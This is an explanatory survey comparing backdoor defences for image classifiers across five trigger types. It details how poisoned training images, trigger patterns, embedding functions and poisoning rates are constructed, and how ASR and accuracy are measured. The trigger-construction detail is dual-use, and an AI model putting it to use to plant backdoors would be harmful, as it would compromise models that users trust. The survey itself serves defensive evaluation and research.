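# Comparing backdoor defences across trigger types: chessboard, single-pixel, BadNet, unicolour and blended triggers

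## What is a backdoor attack, and what counts as mitigating one?

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. In an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, the trigger can be a small patch, a single altered pixel or a faint texture across the whole picture. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack and tested it on US road signs. The backdoored network classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign had something like a yellow Post-it note on it, while its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%.

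Work on defences followed quickly. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers that propose defences, all published between 2018 and 2025. Comparing these defences is difficult because a method that removes one kind of trigger may not remove another.

### From a relabelled picture to a wrong answer

A classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters. It takes an image as a list of numbers, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the parameters to make the predictions match the labels on a set of training images as closely as possible. A separate set of test images then shows how well the classifier does on images it was not trained on.

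Much of the research on backdoors uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. The photographs are divided into ten classes, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

The usual way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which means adding images that contain the trigger to the training data. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify images with the trigger as "truck", the target class. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, overwrites a 3-by-3-pixel square with a fixed patch of random noise, and changes the label from "dog" to "truck". Dog is then a source class, a class whose images the attacker wants misclassified as the target. In one set of CIFAR-10 attacks in *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), every class except the target was a source class, and each attack added 500 such images to the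 training data, about 1% of the total.

Nothing else about training needs to change. Real trucks differ in colour, angle and background, so the model has to learn what they have in common. The poisoned pictures all contain the same nine pixels of noise and all carry the label "truck", so the model easily learns to associate the two. At test time, the model labels a new photograph of a dog "dog", but it labels the same photograph "truck" if someone pastes the noise patch onto it. Across the *MM-BD* attacks of this kind, the models assigned 99.92% of the patched test images to the target class. Accuracy on unpatched images averaged 91.59%, against 91.64% for models with no backdoor.

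A simplified case from the same paper gives an idea of how strong the association must be. Take a linear classifier, which scores each class $c$ by a weighted sum $w_c \cdot x$ of the pixel values, and suppose that after training the labelled class beats every other class by at least $\tau$ on every training image. For a clean dog picture $x$, and for the same picture with a trigger $v$ added and the label "truck", this gives

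$$w_{dog} \cdot x - w_{truck} \cdot x \ge \tau$$

$$w_{truck} \cdot (x+v) - w_{dog} \cdot (x+v) \ge \tau$$

Adding the two lines makes $x$ drop out:

$$w_{truck} \cdot v - w_{dog} \cdot v \ge 2\tau$$

The trigger alone has to favour truck over dog by twice the usual margin, because half of that cancels the evidence for a dog and the other half gives truck the usual lead. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only an intuition about them, but it suggests why a backdoor might leave unusually large signals inside a model.

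The attacker keeps accuracy on clean images nearly unchanged so that the user will accept the model. In the setting Gu and colleagues describe, the user tests the model on held-out images and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a threshold. Those images contain no triggers, so a backdoored model passes. A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is a tiny change computed to fool a model on one particular image. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Neural Cleanse* that an adversarial change made for one image does nothing on another and requires no tampering with the model, whereas one backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images because the model has learned it.

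Attackers can also plant a backdoor by editing a model's parameters directly, or by using a "clean-label" attack, which poisons images of the target class without changing any label.

### What the defender has to work with

In the post-training setting, a defender has downloaded a finished model and cannot check its training data for poison, as the person who trained it could. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed belong to this setting. They regard this as a weakness because it neglects earlier stages at which a defence can do more. Their criticism is fair for anyone who controls the training, but it is little help to someone who has only the model.

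*MM-BD* states the usual assumptions about the defender. The defender does not know whether there is an attack or what the trigger looks like. They cannot access the training data, perhaps because a company owns it or because the system is old and nobody kept it. They also have no clean model for the same task, or they would use that instead. They do have the model itself and a clean set, which is a small collection of trustworthy images from every class.

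The missing training data matter most because they contain the trigger. A defender at the training stage has 500 examples of it, though they may be hard to find, while a post-training defender has none and must either guess the trigger from the model's behaviour or work without it.

The defender also can't train a new model from the clean set. The repair methods in *MM-BD* use between 20 and 500 clean images per class, compared with 5,000 in the original training set, and Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, note that such a set is too small to train an accurate classifier from scratch. Finding a replacement model may also be impractical, for example if the user has an uncommon task or is tied to a particular supplier's model (Wang, Yao and colleagues).

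### Detection and mitigation

The word "defence" covers several jobs. One is detecting a backdoored model, which means deciding whether a model contains a backdoor and, usually, which class is the target. That is enough if the user can discard the model. If not, the user still has no safe way to run it, because detecting the backdoor does not identify which input images carry the trigger.

A filter that detects triggers checks input images one at a time. It can block a suspicious image and may expose the person who sent it, but it does not make the model classify the patched image of a dog as a dog.

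Mitigation aims to produce a model that people can keep using. According to Li and colleagues, the model must assign fewer images containing the trigger to the target class, classify those images correctly, and stay relatively accurate on clean images. Some methods retrain the model briefly on clean images (fine-tuning), some delete internal units that look suspicious (pruning), and some leave the parameters unchanged and cap the signals that pass between layers.

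Detection and mitigation can overlap. *Neural Cleanse* counts an input filter as a form of mitigation. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) combine the two in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*. They run a copy of the model with capped activations beside the original, use the gap between the two outputs to flag likely triggers, and can then use the capped copy's answer for the flagged pictures. To cover such cases, mitigation can be defined as changing a trained model, or how it is run, so that the trigger stops working and normal accuracy is preserved.

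A defence that detects a backdoor may still fail to mitigate it. The *MM-BD* detector correctly identified 27 of 30 models with a chessboard trigger and several source classes, but the repair method from the same paper, given 20 clean images per class, left that trigger working on 99.5% of images.

Researchers disagree about whether to check a model for a backdoor before repairing it. Li and colleagues argue for checking first, because repairing a model that has no backdoor lowers its accuracy for no benefit. The capping method of 2023 lowered average accuracy on such models from 91.4% to 87.5%. Its designers still apply it to every model, so that the repair does not depend on a detector being right. The *MM-BD* detector, for instance, missed 3 of those 30 chessboard models and raised a false alarm on 4 of 30 clean ones. Which policy is better depends on how common attacks are, and on whether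 a missed backdoor is worse than a few points of lost accuracy.

### Two rates, and why one is not enough

Two numbers carry most of the evidence about mitigation. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-bearing test images from source classes that it assigns to the target class. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to image $x$, $y$ for the true class, $t$ for the target class and $\tilde{x}$ for the image with the trigger added. Let $D$ be the clean test set and $D_S$ the part of it that comes from source classes. Then

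$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{\#\{x \in D : f(x) = y\}}{\#D}$$

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{x \in D_S : f(\tilde{x}) = t\}}{\#D_S}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of".

Restricting the count to source classes matters because a truck that the model calls a truck is not a success for the attacker. If all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were counted, a clean model that recognised 91% of trucks would start with an "attack success rate" of about 9%. Recent work therefore leaves out the target class. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) counts over the other 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) uses the same rule. When an attack has only one source class, the count covers 1,000 images.

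Even so, the floor is not exactly zero, because a clean model mistakes some cars for trucks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) therefore also computes both rates for a matching clean model on the same triggered images, so that the difference between the models isolates the backdoor's effect.

An invented example shows how the two rates work together. The target class is truck and the other nine classes are all source classes.

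| Model | Clean images correct (of 10,000) | ACC | Triggered images called "truck" (of 9,000) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 9,160 | 91.6% | 8,990 | 99.9% |
| After a good repair | 8,950 | 89.5% | 180 | 2.0% |
| Answers "frog" to everything | 1,000 | 10.0% | 0 | 0.0% |

The last model never predicts "truck", so its ASR is zero. But it is useless, because it classifies only the 1,000 frogs correctly. A ranking by ASR alone would put it ahead of the good repair.

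Milder versions of this appear in real results. Han and colleagues tested methods that filter poisoned images out of the training data. This setting differs from post-training repair, but ASR and clean accuracy are calculated the same way. One filter, FLARE, had the lowest ASR on three of four attacks, at 7% to 10%, but the resulting models classified only 46% to 55% of clean images correctly, compared with about 95% for undefended models.

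So a claim of mitigation needs both ASR and clean accuracy (ACC), along with a limit on how much accuracy can be lost. *MM-BD* highlights a CIFAR-10 result when ASR is at most 10% and ACC at least 87%, for models that began at around 91%. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* allows its defences to reduce clean accuracy by at most 5%. These cut-offs are conventions, and a method can pass one and fail another. Neither ASR nor ACC measures whether a repaired model classifies triggered images correctly. If it calls the patched dog a frog, the attack has failed but the answer is still wrong. Recovered accuracy measures the share of triggered images given their true class.

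### Why one trigger is not enough for a test

Many defences, such as *Neural Cleanse*, rely on assumptions about what a trigger looks like. For each class, *Neural Cleanse* searches for the smallest patch that, when pasted onto clean images, makes the model assign them all to that class. These patches have to be fairly large in a clean model, but in a backdoored model a patch no bigger than the real trigger should be enough for the target class, so an unusually small patch indicates a backdoor. To repair the model, the defender pastes the recovered patch onto clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes on them. This method relies on the trigger being something like a small patch. If it isn't, the search may recover the wrong pattern, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to ignore something the attacker never used.

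The *MM-BD* experiments show how much a detector's score can depend on the match between its assumptions and the trigger. With several source classes, *Neural Cleanse* correctly identified 29 of 30 models whose trigger was a noise patch, but only 11 of 30 whose trigger was one brightened pixel. PT-RED, a detector that assumes a faint pattern added to the image, identified only 4 of 30 models with the noise patch but all 30 with the single pixel. Which detector appears better therefore depends on which trigger is tested.

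How well repair works also depends on the trigger. When Wang and colleagues applied the *Neural Cleanse* repair in their 2023 comparison, average ASR fell to 28% for a noise patch but stayed at 99.6% for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image and has no patch to find.

However, the match between a defence's assumptions and the trigger is only a rough guide to whether the defence will work, so it still needs to be tested. *Neural Cleanse* also identified all 30 models with a chessboard trigger and several source classes, even though a chessboard covers the entire image rather than a small patch.

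Much of the published evidence lacks that check. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says that most mitigations were designed for fixed trigger patterns, and Abad and colleagues found that most evaluations use simple, visible patches. A defence designed for and tested on patches will tend to look better than it is. *MM-BD* covers a wider range by attacking the same kind of model with five triggers: a chessboard, a single pixel, a noise patch (the BadNet trigger), a patch of one colour and a semi-transparent patch.

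## What are the five trigger types, and how do they differ?

The five triggers in *MM-BD* differ in their pattern, in how many pixels they change and by how much, and in their embedding function, which is the rule that combines the pattern with a photograph. The embedding function matters as much as the pattern, because a square of noise pasted over a photograph hides what was there, but the same square mixed in faintly leaves the photograph visible.

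A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), which is why researchers write a change of three brightness steps as 3/255.

### Three ways to embed a trigger

Wang and colleagues describe three embedding functions. In the formulas below, $x$ is the clean picture, $\tilde{x}$ is the picture with the trigger, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers position by position.

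An additive trigger $v$ is a list of changes, one for each of the 3,072 values, and the attacker adds it to the picture:

$$\tilde{x} = [x + v]_c$$

The bracket with the $c$ stands for clipping, which sets any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0.

Patch replacement overwrites part of the picture. The mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and $u$ holds the colours of the patch:

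$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot u$$

Blending does the same with a semi-transparent patch, whose opacity $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - \alpha m) \odot x + \alpha m \odot u$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the trigger replaces the pixels under the mask (patch replacement). With $\alpha = 0.2$, each of those pixels becomes a blend of 80% of its original value and 20% of the trigger's.

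If one colour value in a photograph is 200 on the 0–255 scale, adding 75 gives 275, which clipping reduces to 255. Pasting a patch with the value 50 at that position gives 50, whatever the original value was. Blending the same patch at an opacity of 0.2 gives $0.8 \times 200 + 0.2 \times 50 = 170$.

The three functions therefore give the model different things to learn. If the attacker always pastes a patch in the same place, all the poisoned pictures contain identical values there. With an additive trigger, the change is constant but the resulting values vary from picture to picture, so the model has to detect the change from context, such as a pixel that is much brighter than its neighbours. With blending, the change also varies, because it equals $\alpha m \odot (u - x)$. When $\alpha m = 0.2$, for example, a trigger value of 50 darkens a pixel of 200 by 30 but brightens a pixel of 20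 by 6.

Clipping can also weaken or remove an additive trigger. Adding 75 to a pixel value above 180 raises it by less than 75, and a value already at 255 does not change. This may be one reason the single-pixel attacks in *MM-BD* are the weakest of the five before any defence, with an average ASR of about 91%, compared with at least 96% for the others. Patches and blends never need clipping, because a mixture of two valid pixel values is also valid.

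### The five triggers and their origins

The chessboard and single-pixel triggers are additive. To make a chessboard, the attacker raises every other pixel by 3/255 in all three colour channels, so that the changed pixels are arranged like the dark squares on a board. This changes half the pixels, but each value rises by only about 1.2% of the brightness range, so a person is unlikely to notice. Wang and colleagues credit the pattern to Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), who also designed the PT-RED detector.

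For the single-pixel trigger, the attacker picks one pixel at random and raises its three colour values by 75/255, or nearly 30% of the range. The pixel's position is the same in every picture in that attack. *MM-BD* attributes this trigger to Tran, Li and Madry (2018), who studied how to find and remove poisoned images before training.

The BadNet and unicolour triggers both replace a 3-by-3-pixel square, BadNet with random noise and unicolour with a single colour. Wang and colleagues credit the noise patch to Gu and colleagues' *BadNets* and the one-colour patch to *Neural Cleanse*.

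These credits show where *MM-BD* got its patterns, but they don't reliably show who used a pattern first. The yellow sticker that Gu and colleagues put on a stop sign looks more like a one-colour patch than like noise. Wang and colleagues did not present the one-colour patch as a new attack in *Neural Cleanse*. They say that they reproduced attacks from earlier work, and their diagram of the *BadNets* attack uses a white square in the bottom right corner.

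The blend trigger is a 3-by-3 patch of noise mixed in at an opacity of 0.2. Its origin is the hardest to establish. The main text of *MM-BD* credits Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, but the appendix names Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) on poisoning attacks and Xu and colleagues (2021) on META, a detector. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) uses the same patch at the same opacity and credits *Neural Cleanse*. The 2017 paper is the most likely source of the blending technique, since Wang and colleagues also cite it for the general formula, but the source of the small blended patch is less clear.

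### How large is each trigger?

What counts as a small trigger depends on the embedding function. According to Wang and colleagues, an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed keeps the total change small for an additive trigger, the number of pixels small for a patch, and the opacity low for a blend. To make all five triggers comparable, the table gives the same quantities for each, calculated before clipping for a 32-by-32 colour image with values between 0 and 1.

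| Trigger | Embedding | Pixels changed | Largest change to one value | Total size (L2 norm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | Additive | 512 | 0.012 | 0.46 |
| Single pixel | Additive | 1 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| BadNet | Patch replacement | 9 | up to 1 | up to 5.2 |
| Unicolour | Patch replacement | 9 | up to 1 | up to 5.2 |
| Blend | Blending | 9 | up to 0.2 | up to 1.04 |

The L2 norm in the last column is a standard measure of total size: square every change, add the squares and take the square root. The chessboard changes 512 pixels in three colours each, which makes 1,536 values. The single pixel changes three. So

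$$\|v_{chess}\|_2 = \sqrt{1536 \times (3/255)^2} \approx 0.46$$

$$\|v_{pixel}\|_2 = \sqrt{3 \times (75/255)^2} \approx 0.51$$

The two norms are nearly equal because the chessboard changes 512 times as many values, but the single pixel's changes are 25 times as large, and squaring turns 25 into 625. Li and colleagues report a norm of 0.5094 for the same single pixel. For a chessboard with an amplitude of 2/255, they report 0.3074, which matches the formula.

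The size of the change made by the patches and the blend depends on the picture underneath. A 3-by-3 patch covers 27 values, and each can change by at most 1, so the L2 norm of the change is at most $\sqrt{27} \approx 5.2$. The blend changes each value only a fifth as much, so its L2 norm is at most 1.04.

Real cases usually fall well below these limits. A white patch reaches 5.2 on a black background and changes nothing on a white one. If the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the image is mid-grey, the typical (root-mean-square) size is 1.5 for the noise patch and 0.3 for the blend. On that image, the blend is smaller than the chessboard, although its upper limit is more than twice as high.

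**Total size** limits how far a trigger can push a simple model. In the linear classifier described earlier, an additive trigger increases truck's lead over dog by $(w_{truck} - w_{dog}) \cdot v$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$(w_{truck} - w_{dog}) \cdot v \le \|w_{truck} - w_{dog}\|_2 \, \|v\|_2$$

The two sides are equal when the weights line up exactly with the trigger, so the chessboard and the single pixel can have almost the same effect if their weights have the same norm. With aligned weights and a norm of 1, each of the single pixel's three values contributes about 0.17 to the total, whereas each of the chessboard's 1,536 values contributes only 0.0003. The chessboard's contributions add up to a similar total because there are so many of them and they all have the same sign.

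Some detectors also depend on the trigger's total size. Yang and colleagues describe PT-RED as searching for the smallest additive change that moves most pictures from one class to another, and treating an unusually small norm as the sign of a backdoor. In the *MM-BD* tests with several source classes, PT-RED detected every single-pixel model but few BadNet ones. It also detected 29 of 30 chessboard models, 19 blend models and 7 unicolour models. These results roughly follow the order of trigger sizes in the table. But the chessboard and single-pixel triggers also match the embedding function that PT-RED assumes, which is how Wang and colleagues explain the result, so these tests cannot show how much is due to size alone.

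**Peak size**, the largest change to any one value, differs between the two additive triggers. It affects whether a person would notice the change at a particular spot and how strongly the trigger can activate a unit in the network's first layers, since such a unit usually takes input from only a few neighbouring pixels. Wang and colleagues suspect that the chessboard trigger still works against their method of capping large signals because its peak is tiny.

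**Spread**, meaning how many pixels a trigger changes and where they are, matters most to defences that look for a compact patch. *Neural Cleanse* measures a candidate trigger by the number of pixels it replaces, which makes the single pixel the smallest possible trigger and the chessboard a very large one. Yet *Neural Cleanse* did better on the chessboard than on the single pixel, so pixel count alone does not predict what it will detect.

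The BadNet and unicolour triggers have identical entries in the table apart from their names, but one defence detected them at very different rates. META, which learns to recognise backdoored models from a large set of examples, identified 25 of 30 models with BadNet's noise patch and only 9 of 30 with the unicolour patch. The counts were the same whether the attack had one source class or several. The content of a patch therefore matters as well as its size. META may do worse on unicolour patches because flat squares of colour are common in ordinary photographs, for instance in sky or on walls, while a particular square of noise almost never occurs by chance.

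### One name, several triggers

Other papers use the same trigger names for different settings. The table lists some of these versions, again for a 32-by-32 picture before clipping.

| Name | Version | Total size (L2 norm) |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | Alternate pixels raised by 2/255 | 0.31 |
| Chessboard | Alternate pixels raised by 3/255 | 0.46 |
| Chessboard | Alternate pixels raised by 6/255 | 0.92 |
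| Single pixel | Raised by 75/255 | 0.51 |
| Single pixel | Set to 255 | up to 1.73 |
| Blend | 3×3 noise patch, opacity 0.2 | up to 1.04 |
| Blend | Noise over the whole picture, opacity 0.2 | up to 11.1 |
| Blend | Hello Kitty over the whole picture, opacity 0.15 | up to 8.3 |

The chessboard varies least. Yang and colleagues use 3/255, as *MM-BD* does. Li and colleagues use 2/255 on CIFAR-10, but 6/255 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They made the CIFAR-100 trigger stronger to get an effective attack. If a defence works against the chessboard on CIFAR-10 but fails on CIFAR-100, the cause may be that the trigger is three times as strong, and not only that the pictures are harder.

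Single-pixel triggers can differ in their embedding function as well as their settings. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, set one pixel to 255 instead of raising it by a fixed amount. Setting the pixel to 255 is patch replacement with a one-pixel mask. It puts the same white dot in every picture, whereas a raised pixel keeps some of its original colour. The researchers treated the trigger as a patch and reconstructed it with the *Neural Cleanse* search. The reconstructed patterns sent at least 99% of test pictures from the source classes to the target class.

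That looks like a much better result than *Neural Cleanse* had on the raised pixel in *MM-BD*. The difference in trigger might explain part of the gap, but the two teams also trained their models differently and measured different things. One measured how well a reconstructed trigger worked once the target class was known, and the other measured whether the detector found the backdoor and its target class. The two results are therefore not conflicting findings about the same single-pixel attack.

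The trigger that Yang and colleagues call "1-pixel" alters four pixels on TinyImageNet, a collection of larger, 64-by-64 pictures. If each pixel rises by 75/255, the trigger's total size doubles to 1.02.

"BadNet" and "BadNets" cover an even wider range of patterns. In *MM-BD*, the name means a patch of noise. In the 2021 test-time paper, Li and colleagues credit *BadNets* for a 3-by-3 white box, which *MM-BD* would class as unicolour. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, use the name for a 3-by-3 black-and-white checkerboard in the bottom right-hand corner. This checkerboard is easy to confuse with the chessboard trigger, but it is a visible patch of nine pixels, whereas the chessboard trigger is a faint texture over the whole picture.

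The size of the patch also grows with the picture. In *MM-BD* the BadNet patch is 5 by 5 on TinyImageNet. Li and colleagues use 6 by 6 there, and 21 by 21 on two collections with pictures 224 and 256 pixels wide, because their networks did not learn smaller triggers on these harder collections. A 21-by-21 patch covers 0.9% of a 224-by-224 picture, the same share as a 3-by-3 patch on CIFAR-10, but its largest possible L2 norm is 36 instead of 5.2. The norm of a chessboard also grows, from 0.46 to 0.92 when the picture goes from 32 to 64 pixels wide at the same amplitude. Norms are therefore comparable only between pictures of the same size.

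The name "Blend" has the least consistent meaning. In *MM-BD* and in Yang and colleagues' work, it means the small patch of faint noise. Wu and Wang spread the noise over the whole picture at the same opacity of 0.2, while Li and colleagues blend in a picture of Hello Kitty at 0.15. The last two groups both credit their versions to Chen, Liu and colleagues.

The three attacks have similar opacities, but their triggers differ in size and pattern. Noise over the whole picture covers 1,024 pixels, while the small patch covers nine, so the noise's largest possible norm is more than ten times the patch's. The Hello Kitty picture is also large, but it has outlines and areas of flat colour that random noise lacks. A defence could therefore remove Wu and Wang's "Blend" and fail on the blended trigger in *MM-BD* without the two results contradicting each other.

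### What a paper has to state

Because names are unreliable, a paper needs to give enough detail for a reader to rebuild the trigger. The embedding function matters most, because without it "a single bright pixel" could mean either an addition or a replacement. The strength of the trigger comes next, given as an amplitude for an additive trigger or an opacity for a blend. An amplitude also needs a scale, since a change of 3 is barely visible if values run from 0 to 255 and makes no sense if they run from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues say in their 2021 paper that they used a chessboard but give no amplitude, so a reader cannot tell whether it was the version with a norm of 0.31, 0.46 or something else.

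The pattern also needs a more specific description than "noise", because noise with evenly spread values has more very dark and very bright pixels than noise clustered around mid-grey, and so tends to change a picture more. Wu and Wang describe their blended noise as Gaussian (bell-shaped) in the main text but as uniform in the appendix. A paper should also say whether all attacks share one noise pattern or each attack gets a new one.

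Any report of the patch's size should also give the picture's size, and it should describe the position just as carefully. For the single pixel, *MM-BD* states that one random position applies to every picture in an attack. For the blend, it describes the location as "randomly selected and fixed … for each image in each attack", which could mean one position for the whole attack or a separate one for each picture. Separate positions would make the trigger harder to learn, because the model would have to recognise the patch anywhere in the picture.

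Li and colleagues randomly crop their training pictures and flip some of them from left to right, a common way of adding variety to the training data. If this happens after the trigger is added, it changes the trigger too. Flipping moves a patch to the opposite side of the picture. In a picture 32 pixels wide, it also moves every raised pixel of a chessboard to a place that was not raised before. The model then trains on several versions of the trigger, although the attacker designed only one.

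One sentence is enough to describe a trigger. For example, a blended trigger could be described as "a 3×3 patch of uniform noise, drawn once per attack and blended at opacity 0.2 into 32×32 pictures, at one random position per attack, before cropping and flipping".

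## How are attack ensembles built, and how is attack strength varied?

Even a complete description of a trigger doesn't settle how an attack will turn out. Two models poisoned with the same chessboard can differ in their target class, in which photographs carry the trigger and in the random numbers used during training. A defence may repair one of them and fail on the other. Researchers therefore train a group of backdoored models for each trigger and average the results. Such a group is an attack ensemble. (Elsewhere in machine learning, an "ensemble" usually means several models that vote on one answer. Here each model stands alone.)

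### Ten ensembles and about 300 models

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues combined each of their five triggers with two settings for the source classes. The S ("single") setting uses one source class, and the M ("multiple") setting uses all nine classes other than the target. This gives ten ensembles, with names such as chessboard-S and BadNet-M.

For each BadNet-S attack in the ensemble, they randomly picked a target class and then a source class. They made 500 poisoned images from the source class using a noise patch, then trained one ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, for 60 passes through the data.

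All attacks in an ensemble use the same trigger type, trigger size, amplitude or opacity, number of poisoned images, network and training settings. They differ in target class and, in the S setting, also in source class. The single-pixel and blended triggers also get random positions. Wang and colleagues don't state whether each BadNet attack gets new noise, or how they chose the colour and position of the unicolour patch.

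The chessboard has no position or noise to vary, and in chessboard-M the target class determines the source classes. The target class is therefore the only design choice, which gives ten possible designs. Single-pixel-M has 10,240, because each of the ten target classes can be paired with any of 1,024 pixels. A chessboard ensemble thus tests a defence on a narrower range of attacks than a single-pixel ensemble of the same size.

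Wang and colleagues describe ten attacks per ensemble in the main text, but the caption of their detection table gives 30. The detection rates in that table are multiples of one thirtieth (90%, 93.3%, 96.7%), so 30 must be right there, which makes 300 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 30 clean ones. In an appendix, they report detections out of ten on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. Perhaps they enlarged the ensembles late and kept some older results. Their mitigation results are averages, so they could come from ensembles of either size.

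The design is smaller for the other datasets. CIFAR-100 and GTSRB have only M ensembles, because a single class has too few images to poison for a successful attack. TinyImageNet has one ensemble, BadNet-M, because training takes so long. M also has a different meaning for TinyImageNet, where it refers to ten source classes chosen at random from a possible 199.

Other groups vary different things. Li and colleagues trained five attacks per setting on CIFAR-10 and always used class 9 (truck) as the target in single-target attacks, so their averages don't cover other target classes. Yang and colleagues trained ten models per attack with random targets and ran each detector five times on every model. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark, with 16 mitigation methods and 288 attack scenarios, which combine eight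 attacks, three datasets, four network designs and three poisoning ratios. It repeats each test ten times with a different random choice of clean images, which shows how much a defence depends on its clean set but not how much one BadNet attack differs from the next.

### One source class or several

For each trigger, Wang and colleagues used the same number of poisoned images in the S and M settings, and the average ASR before any defence differs by less than one percentage point. S and M do not mean "small" and "medium", or a weak and a strong version of an attack.

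Chessboard-S and chessboard-M differ in where the poisoned images come from. In chessboard-S, all 2,000 come from one class that has 5,000 training photographs. In chessboard-M, the same number is spread over nine classes, or about 222 each. In the S setting, the model is trained on many triggered dogs labelled "truck" but no triggered cats.

The setting also changes which test images are used to compute ASR. The S setting uses 1,000 images from one class, and the M setting uses 9,000 from nine classes. The smaller number makes each S result less precise, but the choice of classes probably matters more. A clean model mistakes some cats for dogs but hardly ever mistakes a frog for a truck, so an S attack from cat to dog has a higher baseline ASR. Each M attack averages over nine pairs of source and target, while an S ensemble needs nine attacks to cover as many.

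Counting only the source class also hides the attack's effect on other classes. Yang and colleagues measured "collateral damage", the share of triggered images from classes other than the source and target that the model assigns to the target class. In their CIFAR-10 attacks with a single source class, it was 54% for BadNet, 58% for the chessboard, 36% for the single pixel and 42% for the blended patch. So an attack meant for one class often works on others too. This is to be expected, because the poisoned data contains no correctly labelled triggered images from those other classes.

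In Yang and colleagues' "mixed-label" version, the attacker also puts the trigger on images from the other classes and leaves their labels correct, using as many of these as there are mislabelled images. Collateral damage fell to about 25% for BadNet, 24% for the chessboard, 4% for the single pixel and 6% for the blended patch, while ASR stayed above 91%. Two S attacks with the same ASR can therefore cause quite different amounts of collateral damage. A defence tested in the S setting should also be scored on the other eight classes, because otherwise a repair that protects only the source class will look complete.

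Neither setting is harder for every defence. *Neural Cleanse* identified every chessboard-M model but only 20 of the 30 chessboard-S models, as expected of a method that looks for a pattern that works on every class. For the single-pixel trigger, it identified more S models (17) than M models (11).

### All-to-one and all-to-all attacks

An all-to-one attack sends all other classes to one target class. The M setting does this on CIFAR-10 but not on TinyImageNet, where most classes are not sources.

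In an all-to-all attack, every class is both a source and a target. The usual rule, which Li and colleagues follow, numbers the $K$ classes from 0 and sends each one to the next, with the last going back to the first. A triggered image of class $y$ should get the label $(y+1) \bmod K$, so the success rate becomes

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{x \in D : f(\tilde{x}) = (y+1) \bmod K\}}{\#D}$$

No class drops out of the count, because none is already where the attacker wants it.

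An all-to-all attack is harder for the model to learn than an all-to-one attack, where it can ignore the rest of the image once it has detected the trigger. In an all-to-all attack, it must still recognise a dog to give the wrong label assigned to dogs, so its ASR is unlikely to rise much above its accuracy. In tests by Li and colleagues, all-to-all BadNet models had an average ASR of 86.6%, against 95.7% for all-to-one. Their clean accuracy was 91.2%, so the backdoor worked on roughly 95% of the images the model could be expected to recognise. The all-to-all attacks also needed more poisoned images. Li and colleagues used 300 per class instead of 100, and the single-pixel trigger required 800 per class, or 8,000 in total.

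Wang and colleagues built their all-to-all attacks by pairing sources and targets at random and generating a separate BadNet pattern for each of the ten pairs. Their models therefore contain something like ten single-source backdoors, whereas each of Li and colleagues' models has one trigger whose effect depends on the class. Both kinds of attack are called "all-to-all", but a defence could work against one and not the other.

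All-to-all attacks need separate ensembles because averaging them with all-to-one attacks would mix starting points that differ by nine points. All-to-all attacks also undermine any defence that looks for one unusual class. The *MM-BD* detector compares the most extreme class with the rest, but in an all-to-all attack the rest are targets too. Wang and colleagues could still use their statistic to tell attacked classes from clean ones, but only with a threshold set from outside knowledge.

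### Equal success, unequal effort

Wang and colleagues chose the number of poisoned images separately for each trigger, so that every attack would have a high attack success rate (ASR). These are the numbers of poisoned images for CIFAR-10, with the average ASR before any defence.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Relative to 50,000 clean images | ASR, S | ASR, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 2,000 | 4% | 99.94% | 99.94% |
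| Single pixel | 1,000 | 2% | 91.09% | 91.28% |
| Blend | 1,000 | 2% | 96.36% | 96.86% |
| BadNet | 500 | 1% | 99.41% | 99.92% |
| Unicolour | 500 | 1% | 97.78% | 98.44% |

Tuning attacks this way is reasonable because a fair test of a defence needs backdoors that work. But attacks tuned to similar success can still use different amounts of poisoned data. The chessboard attacks have four times as many poisoned images as the BadNet attacks. If a defence removes the BadNet backdoors but not the chessboard ones, we can't tell from these ensembles whether the cause is the pattern or the extra 1,500 poisoned images.

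Even the outcomes are only roughly equal. In the S setting, the single-pixel attacks start at an average ASR of 91.1%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far results lie from the average) of 7.8 points. Since no attack can exceed 100%, this much spread around that average is possible only if at least one attack had an ASR of about 85% or lower.

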